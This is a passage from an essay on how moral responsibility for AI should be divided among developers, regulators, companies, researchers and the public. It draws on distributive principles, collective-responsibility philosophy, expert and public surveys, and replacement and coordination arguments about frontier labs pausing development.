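**Effectiveness** means giving responsibility to those who would achieve most with it. Persson and Hedlund value effectiveness only as a means to other things. This criterion suggests that large companies, international organisations and the governments of rich countries should do more than most individuals. Leaving individuals out altogether might even be most effective. Environmental ethicists still debate this question in their own field, and Persson and Hedlund leave it open for AI. They add that an apparently effective distribution can fail because the people who have to carry it out think it grossly unfair.

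**Equality** can mean that everyone carries the same share of the responsibility, or that people divide it in whatever way makes the risks and benefits of AI more equal. For climate change, the philosopher Peter Singer proposed equal shares as the natural starting point, to be abandoned only for good reasons. With AI there is a very good reason, because a frontier developer and a pensioner differ so much in knowledge, money and power. If the aim is a more equal outcome, people who are good at bringing it about should do more. But Persson and Hedlund expect that involving more and different groups would also help, because they would notice risks and benefits that others miss. This seems likely, though this benefit has to be weighed against the value of expert knowledge.

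**Desert** means that people should receive benefits and burdens according to what they have done. Persson and Hedlund adapt the principle, which seems unsuited to responsibility for the future, by counting the risks of future harm that an actor creates as well as the harm that has already happened. A developer that releases a model capable of helping with cyberattacks has created a risk, so it has greater responsibility from that day even if no attack ever takes place. This makes the principle much more useful for AI, but somebody has to estimate the risk, which is no easier than estimating future benefits.

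Persson and Hedlund treat merit like guilt, so creating possible benefits also increases an actor's responsibility. A reckless developer and one working on a cure for malaria would both bear more responsibility. Dividing responsibility by desert in this way picks out actors who have a large effect on AI, whether or not they have behaved well. Persson and Hedlund accept that the result will often match the familiar principle that responsibility should follow control. They leave open whether people who work with AI also bear more responsibility in their private lives, as consumers and citizens.

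**Need** is the most surprising principle when applied to AI. In climate ethics it usually means that the poor should carry less of the burden, though a few people take it to mean that those in danger should protect themselves. Persson and Hedlund define need as vulnerability to AI's effects. Because they think responsibility has to come with influence, they suggest that vulnerable people should have more responsibility for how AI develops. A claimant whose benefits depend on an automated system would then have more responsibility for how such systems develop than a millionaire who will never deal with one.

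The claimant might prefer influence without responsibility, and it is not obvious why she couldn't have it. Persson and Hedlund adapt a more attractive version of the principle from Karl Marx's slogan about abilities and needs. On this version, those most able to guide AI are responsible for ensuring that it benefits the most vulnerable, so vulnerability helps to define the goal rather than who must pursue it.

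### Ability as a limit, and as something people owe

Almost all philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a responsibility to do what they cannot do. Ability therefore limits every other principle for dividing responsibility. A person may have caused a harm, profited from it and stand to suffer most from it, but she cannot be responsible for preventing it if nothing she could do would make a difference.

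*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sets a similar standard for the responsibilities that come with a job. An actor should have the abilities and support to meet them, and they should not conflict with its other duties. For example, it is unrealistic to expect a person in a self-driving car to take over in an instant. A manager also should not make an engineer responsible for delivering a system by a date that leaves no time to make it safe.

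Ability can also be a reason for giving someone more responsibility. A common objection is that this punishes people for having learned something useful. Persson and Hedlund reply that responsibility is an advantage as well as a burden. They also ask whether "can" implies "ought". This is false as a general rule, especially for technology, where people can do many things that they should not. It is more plausible when everyone agrees that something should be done and the only question is who should do it. Even then, Persson and Hedlund want to consider the burden on each person, so that the most able don't end up with an unreasonable share of the work or the influence. They add that knowledge of ethics or political science may matter as much as technical ability.

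Persson and Hedlund argue that a further responsibility arises because people can gain abilities. If there are good moral reasons for a group to have more responsibility for AI, its members may have to learn what they need to know, and everyone able to help them should do so. For example, a town council might have to decide whether to buy an AI system for allocating social housing but have nobody who understands the test results. On this view, the council should train someone or find an adviser, and the national government should help to pay.

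Inability should not always be an excuse, because a company could then escape responsibility for monitoring its model by dismissing the people who monitor it. But training takes time and money, so most of the responsibility for increasing other people's abilities falls on those who already have plenty of resources, such as governments, universities and large companies. If they do nothing, the council is not responsible for what it still cannot do, though it may be responsible for not having asked for help.

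### Young's four parameters

Young's social connection model is an account of shared responsibility for unjust structures. Her best-known example is the clothing industry, in which shoppers, retailers and factory owners all help keep sweatshops going, mostly without meaning any harm. Since nearly everyone is connected to some injustice, people need a way to decide what to do first. *Reflecting on choices and responsibility in palliative care* applies her ideas to doctors and nurses who treat dying patients in poor areas. They cannot abolish poverty, but they can consider their position in relation to it and work out their part in a collective effort.

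Young proposed four things to consider:

- **Power** is influence over the processes that produce the injustice. People should concentrate on the problems they can affect most.
- **Privilege** is what some people gain from the structure. Those who gain can often change their habits without serious hardship, so they should do more than others.
- **Interest** is what people stand to gain from change. The victims of an injustice have the greatest interest in ending it and often understand it best, so they share the responsibility too.
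- **Collective ability** is the chance to act through an organisation that already exists, such as a trade union, a church or a group of shareholders.

Power and privilege resemble the position and benefit principles. Interest resembles need in Persson and Hedlund's sense, and people who feel they have already suffered enough can make the same complaint about it. Collective ability is new. The annotator in Nairobi who prepares data for AI systems can change very little alone, but may be able to change her working conditions through a union. Young intended her parameters to help people think about their own part, not to let an outsider calculate everyone's share.

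### A worked example

Suppose the goal is to prevent anyone from secretly using AI to influence how people vote in a national election. There are four actors. A frontier developer sells access to its model. A small company has used the model to build an app that writes messages from imaginary neighbours, and one party used the app at the last election. A regulator can demand records from companies and fine them. A voter receives the messages.

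The scores below are invented. They run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more responsibility under that principle. Position, capacity and ability share a row because all three concern what an actor can do. Effectiveness here also depends on whether the actor would be likely to do it.

| Principle | Developer | Regulator | App maker | Voter | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution (harm already caused) | 5 | 1 | 8 | 0 | App maker |
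| Benefit (gains from AI) | 9 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Developer |
| Position, capacity and ability | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 | Developer |
| Cost (how little the actor's part would cost it) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 6 | Developer |
| Effectiveness | 7 | 8 | 3 | 1 | Regulator |
| Equality (equal shares) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Nobody |
| Desert (risks created) | 9 | 1 | 6 | 0 | Developer |
| Need (vulnerability to AI) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | Voter |

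The app maker comes first under contribution, because its app sent the messages last time. The developer ranks above it under desert, because thousands of other companies could build similar apps on the developer's next model. The developer has the most ability, but it earns money from every message, so the regulator comes first under effectiveness. The voter comes second under cost only because she can do so little, so cost makes sense only when combined with ability.

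A simple way to treat ability as a limit is to cap each actor's score at its ability score. Under contribution, the app maker's score then falls from 8 to 4, because it can shut down its own app but not its rivals' apps, and the developer comes first with 5. The app maker should still shut down its own app. Under need, the voter's score falls from 9 to 1, and she drops from first place to last. If clear labels and a telephone line for reporting suspicious messages raised her ability from 1 to 5, she would come first again. Persson and Hedlund's claim that people can owe each other ability would therefore change the result.

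Adding up the scores settles very little, because a list with fewer overlapping principles would produce a different order. If we leave out equality and the limit on ability, the developer gets 49, the app maker 32, the regulator 25 and the voter 19. The regulator comes third although it would be the most effective, mainly because contribution, benefit and desert overlap and all three give it almost no points.

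The principles conflict less if who should act and who should pay are treated as separate questions. Ability and effectiveness are the best guides to who should act, while contribution, benefit and desert are better guides to who should pay. In this case, the regulator could write and enforce rules against secret AI campaigning, and the developer could watch for it and cut off customers who do it. The developer and the app maker could pay for the regulator's extra staff, since the developer gains most from the technology and the app maker did most of the harm. The voter would keep a small responsibility, perhaps only to report suspicious messages she notices.

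### What experts think

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is responsible for addressing AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received ratings from between 34 and 163 experts.

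For each risk, the experts rated seven types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most of them. The affected public, meaning people whom AI affects whether or not they use it, mostly received 2 or 3. When the experts rated vulnerability instead, users and the affected public received the highest ratings, with medians of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an online summary, calls this difference a responsibility gap. Such a gap is not unusual in itself, since airline passengers are also much more vulnerable to a crash than the engineers responsible for preventing one.

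The experts mostly disagreed that vulnerable people should have more responsibility. One wrote that "assigning responsibility to them risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". Persson and Hedlund could reply that the public should become more able to act, but a survey of who is responsible now does not test that proposal.

Some experts dissented. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife, and argued that if manufacturers were responsible for stabbings, they would sell only blunt knives. Another thought the organisation that deploys a model should be primarily responsible for privacy, because it decides what data to collect and how long to keep it. Both objections concern who has control, and the experts disagreed more about this than about whether control matters.

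It is hard to say exactly what the ratings mean, because the experts gave a single rating for three things. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far the actor should lead efforts to address the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm). A developer's 5 might therefore mean that it ought to act, that it is able to act, or that it is causing the problem. Capability and causal influence are close to the ability and contribution principles, which are possible reasons for an obligation. The rating therefore combines the reasons with the conclusion, and cannot show which reasons the experts found convincing. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate who could act from who should.

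Interviews are better suited to finding out people's reasons. For a 2025 paper, Hedlund and Persson interviewed experts with influence over AI development who worked in research, private companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations. The interviewees disagreed about how to divide the responsibility for safety and democracy, but influence emerged as an important basis for it. That is close to the position principle, and to what most of the Delphi panel seem to have had in mind. Several interviewees also thought about the practical measures that responsibility would require. In Goodin's terms, they were turning a responsibility for a result into duties to do particular things. Interviews of this kind don't show how common each view is among experts in general.

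### What expert and public opinion can show

Experts have useful knowledge about who can do what. If most of them believe that a model's developer can prevent a certain misuse and that its users cannot, that is good evidence about what each can do, which limits what each can be responsible for. Experts have no similar authority on whether those who benefit should pay, or on how much equality should count. Saeri and colleagues accept that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data would not remove it. Experts may not even mean the same thing by "responsibility". Ipsos' *Debating Responsible AI* (2023), based on interviews with experts in the United Kingdom, found no overall agreement on what "responsible AI" means in theory or in practice.

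Experts may also have interests in how responsibility is divided. NUS's *Responsibility for AI* (2026), which reports on a round-table discussion in Singapore, notes that developers may want to limit their liability and that companies using AI want to minimise their responsibility for what they don't control. Such interests probably did not affect the Delphi ratings much, because only about 4% of the panellists who named their type of employer worked for a frontier AI company, and 5% worked for a government. More than two-thirds worked for universities or other research organisations, so most of them were assigning responsibility to somebody else, which is easier than accepting it. People in companies and ministries might have had more to say about the burdens. The panel was also mostly from North America and Europe, although many of the people AI affects live elsewhere.

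The American public seems to agree that users should not bear all the responsibility. In a poll reported in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, voters preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models to a policy of no regulation that placed all responsibility on users, by 78% to 8%. They also preferred government-led standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and its description of the mandatory standards included a reference to preventing AI from creating bioweapons, which probably made them more attractive.

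Americans largely agree that AI needs rules for safety and security, with 97% in favor, but their views on who should make them are less clear-cut. Gallup found that 54% think the government should, and a similar share think companies should work together on a common set of rules. Together these shares exceed 100%, so some people must want both.

Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports a survey about a case close to the election example. The survey asked 1,000 American adults to rank four options for who is responsible for harmful political content generated by AI. Only 12% put the platform that carried the content first, and 34% put it third. But a platform may be able to remove such content faster than anyone else, so the position principle would give it a larger share of responsibility than most of the public does.

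Neither a poll nor the Delphi study can show whose view is right, but public opinion affects which distributions of responsibility will work. If Persson and Hedlund are right that a distribution fails when people find it grossly unfair, a government that wants platforms to do more will have to persuade the public as well as the platforms.

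## If no single actor decides the outcome, who can be responsible?

A principle can assign responsibility to a company or a government only if such bodies can have responsibilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many writers have doubted that they can. The German sociologist Max Weber thought nobody could tell a genuinely collective action apart from many people doing the same thing. In 1948 the philosopher H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" because he thought it meant blaming people for what others had done. If they were right, all the responsibility for AI would fall on individual engineers, executives and ministers, none of whom decides how AI turns out.

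### Companies and states as agents

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found very poor safety standards throughout Townsend Thoresen, the company that ran the ferry. Yet no individual was found to bear legal responsibility in proportion to the deaths, and the law did not address whether the company itself was responsible. In *Group Responsibility*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) uses the case to argue that some organised groups are responsible in their own right, in addition to their members.

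List admits that wanting somebody to be responsible does not show that a group can be. If a crowd forms in a town centre in a way nobody could have foreseen, and people get hurt in the crush, there may be no responsibility to assign. He therefore starts by defining an agent as something that has beliefs and goals and acts on its surroundings to pursue those goals, a definition that even a thermostat arguably meets. To be fit to bear responsibility, an agent must also be able to judge its choices morally and act on those judgements, have the information it needs to do so, and control its actions.

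A frontier developer meets these conditions fairly well. Its test results and risk assessments record what it believes about its model, its board can ask whether a release would be wrong, and it can hold the model back. A state meets them through its ministries, courts and parliament.

The American philosopher Peter French gave reasons to think that talk of what a company believes is more than shorthand for what its staff believe. He pointed out that some descriptions, such as "disbanded" or "passed an amendment", can be true only of groups. He also argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of its lines of authority and its rules, which turns the acts of individuals into acts of the corporation. For example, a company decides something when its directors vote under those rules, but not when they agree over dinner that the model looks risky.

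List and Philip Pettit, his co-author on earlier work, add an argument from voting. Suppose a company will release a model only if its filter against misuse works and its files are secure from theft. A committee of three votes on each point:

| | Does the filter work? | Are the files secure? | Should we release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
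| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. To be consistent, the committee has to overrule a majority somewhere. If it follows the majority view on each condition, it will release the model although two of its three members, Ben and Chloe, think it should not. Both can then truthfully tell an inquiry that they were against the release. The company is responsible for having a procedure that produces such results, and for changing it.

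Holding a company responsible does not excuse its members. List thinks the company's responsibility exists in addition to theirs, so a manager who hid a failed test is still responsible for hiding it.

### Why the future asks less of a group than the past

Most objections to collective responsibility are about blame. Critics argue that blame requires a bad intention or a guilty mind, and that a group has neither. Matthew Baddorf, for example, argues that groups are not conscious and so are the wrong sort of thing to hold responsible. Others worry that blaming a group is unfair to members who did nothing wrong.

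A group with forward-looking responsibility has to carry out the supervisory duties, as companies and ministries do every day, but it doesn't need to feel guilt or to have meant any harm. This kind of responsibility also raises fewer problems of fairness. An engineer who joined Townsend Thoresen a week after the sinking could reasonably object to being blamed for it, but not to being asked to help make the other ferries safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the metaphysics of forward-looking responsibility is less controversial, and that the dispute is instead about the norms for assigning it.

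Groups also have an advantage over individuals in taking responsibility for the distant future, because a group can survive a complete change of members, as the philosopher David Cooper pointed out. Most people who train AI models in 2026 will have retired by 2070, but a government that takes on a responsibility now can still have it then.

A group must still be able to act to be responsible, which excludes many of the groups people suggest should look after AI. "The AI research community", for example, has no board to make decisions for it, and "the public" cannot hold back an AI release.

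### Groups that have not organised

Virginia Held, an American philosopher, considered such groups in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). In one of her examples, people in an underground carriage watch one passenger strangle another. Together they could easily stop him, and any reasonable person would see that they should. Held thinks they are responsible as a group if they do nothing, even though they are strangers.

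In Held's other, harder example, a building has collapsed on a man, and three passers-by could free him if they worked together, but he dies while they argue about how to move the beams. Held doubts that they are responsible for failing to use any particular method, since it was not obvious which was best, but she thinks they can be responsible for failing to form a group that could choose one.

AI researchers resemble the three passers-by. They disagree about what would make AI safe, so it is hard to fault the whole profession for not adopting a particular remedy. But they attend the same conferences, read each other's papers and often move between the same few companies, so they are able to organise. Many of them did so in July 2026 through an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its September version has 1,386 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief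 scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic.

The passers-by in Held's example can see the trapped man, whereas some AI researchers doubt that there is any danger. Held's argument works best when the danger is plain to any reasonable person. When it is not, the first thing a profession can be responsible for is probably organising a way to find out whether the danger exists, such as shared tests or a common register of accidents.

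The public is much larger, knows less and finds it harder to organise. But it already has organisations that can act, including governments, parties and trade unions, so its main responsibility is to get them to do so. Van de Poel and Sand similarly think it would be odd to make each individual responsible for the whole of climate change, but they accept that individuals have some responsibility to see to it that countries reach agreements. For one voter, responsibility for AI might mean only asking candidates about it and taking their answers into account.

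### Many hands and the poisoned lake

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome that many people's actions produce together. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980, writing about government officials. Treating a company as an agent helps when everyone involved belongs to that company, but not when they are spread across five competing companies and three governments, because no single agent includes them all.

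Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case devised by Gunnar Björnsson. Three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it, so each of the three can truthfully say that the lake would have been poisoned without their dose.

A well-known theory of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza seems to let all three off. On their test, an outcome is under someone's control only if a different action by that person would have led to a different outcome, given what actually happened apart from it. Here no single change makes any difference. Van de Poel and Sand find it wrong to conclude that nobody is responsible, and suggest a weaker test. It is enough that there is at least one possible scenario in which the person's act would make a difference. For the first pourer there are two:

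| What the other two do | Is the lake poisoned if I pour? | And if I don't? | Does my dose matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pours | No | No | No |
| Only one pours | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both pour | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle row covers both scenarios, because either of the other two people might be the one who pours. By symmetry, all three people pass the test.

Van de Poel and Sand concede that this test may be too weak, and expect the right one to lie between it and the stricter test. It does seem too weak for AI. A single student's subscription could conceivably make a company profitable and so pay for a dangerous model, but that hardly makes every student responsible for the model.

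For decisions about the future, a natural remedy is to ask how likely such scenarios are. If each of the other two will pour with probability *p*, independently, my dose decides the outcome with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% if *p* is 0.5, 18% if *p* is 0.9, and zero if the others are certain to pour. Someone deciding whether to pour seldom knows for certain what the others will do, so it is much harder to know beforehand that the outcome will happen anyway than to say so afterwards.

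### Acts too small to matter

The classic treatment of such excuses is *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), in which the British philosopher Jonathan Glover argues that there are several kinds, which need different answers.

One argument for denying responsibility is that my contribution is too small for anybody to notice. Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people, each taking one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits feel guilty, so the next time each of them takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a difference that any villager could notice, but the villagers go just as hungry. If a harm too small to notice counted as zero, the total harm would be zero too. Glover concluded that each small harm has to count as a fraction of the whole.

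The same goes for a company that cuts a week from its safety testing because it thinks one week hardly matters. If every developer does this with every model, a lot of testing never happens.

Some acts also matter more than they seem to because of how other people respond to them. Glover called these effects spirals. When one company drops a precaution, for example, its competitors find it harder to justify their own to shareholders.

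Glover also considered fairness. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes, reports that he contrasted someone who stops helping to push a car with someone who doesn't vote. Only the first seemed to him to treat others unfairly, because they then have to push harder. The notes object that leaving others to do one's share can be unfair even if they are no worse off. That seems right, and it would apply to a developer that relied on its rivals' published safety research while publishing none of its own.

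### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

The replacement argument, by contrast, does not depend on the act being small. Suppose a chemist is offered a job developing chemical weapons, and an equally good chemist will take it if she refuses. Her work might contribute a great deal, but the weapons will exist whatever she decides. Counting fractions does not help here, because her substitute would contribute exactly the fraction she withheld. Glover noted that most people find the argument hard to take seriously in such cases, but that it is very hard to fault if only consequences count.

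The argument compares the outcome if I act with the outcome if my substitute does. It is a mistake to compare my acting with nobody acting, unless nobody else would. If *r* is the probability that someone replaces me, then

difference I make = outcome with me − [*r* × outcome with my substitute + (1 − *r*) × outcome with nobody].

A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the argument in numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when your company builds advanced AI quickly, and 60% when anyone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. Suppose we add an invented figure of 95% if nobody builds it until safety research has caught up:

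| Probability that someone else builds it | Chance of a good outcome if we hold back | If we build | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 80% | Build |
| 70% | 70.5% | 80% | Build |
| 43% | About 80% | 80% | Neither |
| 20% | 88% | 80% | Hold back |

On these figures, the argument works if the chance that someone else will build it is above about 43%. With several well-funded companies at the frontier, that chance is surely much higher.

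Anthropic's safety policy relies on similar reasoning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. PC Gamer quotes the new policy's explanation, which is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research.

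But an AI company builds alongside its rival, whereas one chemist replaces another. If the careful company and its rival are equally likely to get there first, the chance of a good outcome is the average of 80% and 60%, or 70%, so the careful company improves it by 10 points rather than 20. If competition makes both hurry and lowers their chances to 70% and 46%, the average is 58%, slightly worse than the 60% chance with the reckless company alone.

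Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic induces others to race by racing at the frontier itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), partly concedes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepting that being ahead speeds up the whole field. But he denies that his strategy is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, and relies instead on influencing other companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

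If this kind of influence raised the rival's chance from 60% to 70%, and nobody hurried, the average would be 75%. Anthropic's presence therefore helps only if its good example does more good than the extra haste does harm, and nobody has measured either effect. The company's own estimate deserves some suspicion, because every developer can believe that its own chance is 80% and its rivals' is 60%, and if they all believe this they will all build, even though they cannot all be right.

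Staff can also argue that quitting would change little. An engineer who leaves a large AI company will probably have a successor of similar ability within months, so her leaving slows the company very little. The same reasoning reduces the good she can claim to do by staying. If she stays because her successor would care less about safety, she needs to do something that her successor would not, such as refusing to sign off on a test that the model failed.

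### When the argument proves too much

Suppose a client can hire either of two contract killers, and if the first refuses the job, the second will do it the next day. The victim dies either way, so the first killer's choice makes almost no difference, and the replacement argument would permit him to accept. If the second killer were crueller, the argument would even require him to accept. Slave traders and torturers could use the same argument to defend what they do.

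The argument therefore shows at most that refusing would not improve the outcome, which justifies the act only if outcomes are all that count. Others hold that a killer violates the victim's right whatever a second killer might do later. Glover discussed what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer who said that the lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him.

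But substitutes are hard to ignore altogether. In an example by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, an army captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to let the others go if a visitor called Jim shoots one of them. If Jim refuses, all twenty die. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, but objected to any theory that made this obvious and left out that Jim himself would be the killer.

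Building AI is more like working in an ordinary dangerous trade than like murder, and people may work in such trades if they take enough care. In these trades it seems reasonable to consider who would do the work otherwise. That consideration is a much weaker argument for supplying AI for uses that would be wrong whoever supplied it. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut back its use of them. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) commented that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in. A company that believes such a use is wrong still has good reason to refuse, just as the first contract killer has good reason to refuse a job that another would take.

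Even where the argument succeeds, it gives a careful developer a reason to build only because that developer would be more careful than whoever would build in its place. If the developer then drops its precautions one by one because its rivals have none, its 80% falls towards 60% and the reason disappears. Williams and Freund had a similar worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They thought the 2026 policy made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, though they noted that the old commitment had always had an escape clause and that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

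The argument also concerns only whether to take on a role, not what a person owes once in it. A lifeguard who took the job because the other applicant couldn't swim still has to watch the water. Likewise, a developer that builds a model because others would have built a worse one is still responsible for supervising it, since no substitute will do that.

### The training delay of 2026

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (its numerical settings) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very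 substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

However, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities and got a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Lifland points out that the company postponed a training run but did not stop its research.

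A measure that sounds smaller might achieve more. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If it continued to do this while AI was taking over AI research, the group predicts that full automation of that research would come a median of about two weeks later, and full automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The wait would recur with every model, slowing the process by which each model helps to build the next. All these figures come from a forecasting model of unprecedented events, so they are better for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

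The delay should be judged by whether it makes Anthropic's own models more secure, as well as by how long it postpones dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has very little efficacy over when those capabilities arrive, because its rivals are also building. It has a great deal over whether its next model is stolen, and six weeks of security work could make a real difference. The problem of many hands therefore affects responsibility for the pace of AI much more than responsibility for preventing theft. A company that cannot set that pace can still secure its own models, and it can't blame its rivals if it fails to do so.

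Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. One LessWrong reader asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and was using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a deception, which may be true but is a weak check. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had proposed a better one, committing Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees.

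### Is there still a duty to seek agreement?

If acting alone achieves so little, a developer might conclude that it has no responsibility for the pace of AI at all. The earlier figures suggest otherwise. The table below gives the chance of a good outcome as the careful company sees it, assuming that nobody hurries:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 95% | 60% |
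| **We build** | 80% | 70% |

We do better to build if the rival builds, since 70% is better than 60%, and to hold back if the rival holds back. If the rival reasons the same way, seeing itself as the careful company, both will build and settle for 70%, although both would prefer 95%, because neither is confident that the other will hold back. The replacement argument is a good reason not to stop alone here, but it is no reason against trying to stop together. Anyone who defends building because 70% is better than 60% has a strong reason to seek the 95%.

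Money makes this harder. If being the only company to build is worth another 20 points to us, building scores 100 when the rival holds back, and we will build whatever the rival does. Confidence that the rival will hold back is then not enough, and an agreement needs penalties or the force of law. Real companies probably lack that confidence and also stand to profit from building alone.

*Pacing the Frontier* describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to stop. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic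 had said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Such requests have a poor record. Felstead recalls the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training and attracted tens of thousands of signatures. No company paused, because none could be confident that the others would. The 2026 letter is more modest, but it addresses this problem better because it asks for a way to check on rivals, which companies lacked in 2023.

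American competition law is another obstacle. It treats some agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever the reasons for them, and an agreement to stop developing models could look like one. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help to prove in court that an agreement existed. Companies also can't count on safety as a defence, since the Supreme Court rejected that defence from an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. So for the companies, seeking agreement includes asking for legislation, as Amodei did in November.

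Asking is not enough, because a company could sign letters for years while racing as hard as ever. Under Goodin's supervisory duties, a company responsible for ensuring, for example, that the leading developers have an agreement they can check must also notice when its efforts are failing and try something else. Williams and Freund apply a similar standard to Anthropic. They argue that if the company believes only strong regulation can solve the collective problem, it should campaign for it harder than it has, though they recognise that the political climate makes this difficult.

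In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An accord like this might make it easier for companies to check on each other, but it is not an agreement to slow down.

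When human survival is at stake, even a small chance of success can justify a lot of lobbying. In the table, an agreement raises the chance of a good outcome from 70% to 95%. If a company's campaigning made an agreement one percentage point more likely, it would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.25 percentage points, or one in 400.

Acting alone can also be a way to seek agreement. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, which probably requires a deal with China. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. On this view, a delay that gains only three days could still help show that a leading company is willing to make a sacrifice. A rival might just as easily treat it as a chance to catch up, so such gestures work better when others can verify them and when the company says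 what it would do in return for a matching step.

Not everyone has reason to seek the same agreement. Amodei wants to slow AI development but thinks stopping it is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes AI can be built safely. Somebody who shares these beliefs would put the top left-hand figure well below 95%, and would have a duty to others to seek a shared limit on the pace of development rather than a halt.

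The duty could also lapse temporarily. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race regardless, Lifland would have American developers resume, as slowly as they can without losing. Even then, the case for building would depend on what rivals were doing, so a developer would have to keep checking whether they had become willing to stop.

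## Can anyone be responsible for effects they cannot foresee or control?

Even a developer with no rivals would have trouble seeing to it that AI turns out well. Its models will do things that nobody on its staff predicted. Some of the effects will appear years after release, and some will be impossible to undo. The developer might appeal to the principle that "ought implies can" and claim that nobody is responsible for such effects. It might plead that it could not control them or that it could not have known about them, and these two excuses need different answers.

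### How much control is enough?

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. Suppose a learner driver turns right at a junction because she wants to, but her instructor has a second set of controls and would have turned the car right if she had not. She lacks regulative control because she could not have made the car go anywhere else. She still has guidance control because she steered the car herself, in a way that responded to her own reasons. Fischer and Ravizza think guidance control is enough to make her responsible for the turn.

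Van de Poel and Sand apply the distinction to the future. Regulative control over an outcome would mean being able to ensure it whatever else happened, which even the careful director of a bus company cannot do. They therefore require only guidance control, under two conditions:

1. The agent knows at least one feasible process that leads to the outcome.
2. The agent can monitor that process and intervene in it, so that in normal circumstances it does lead to the outcome.

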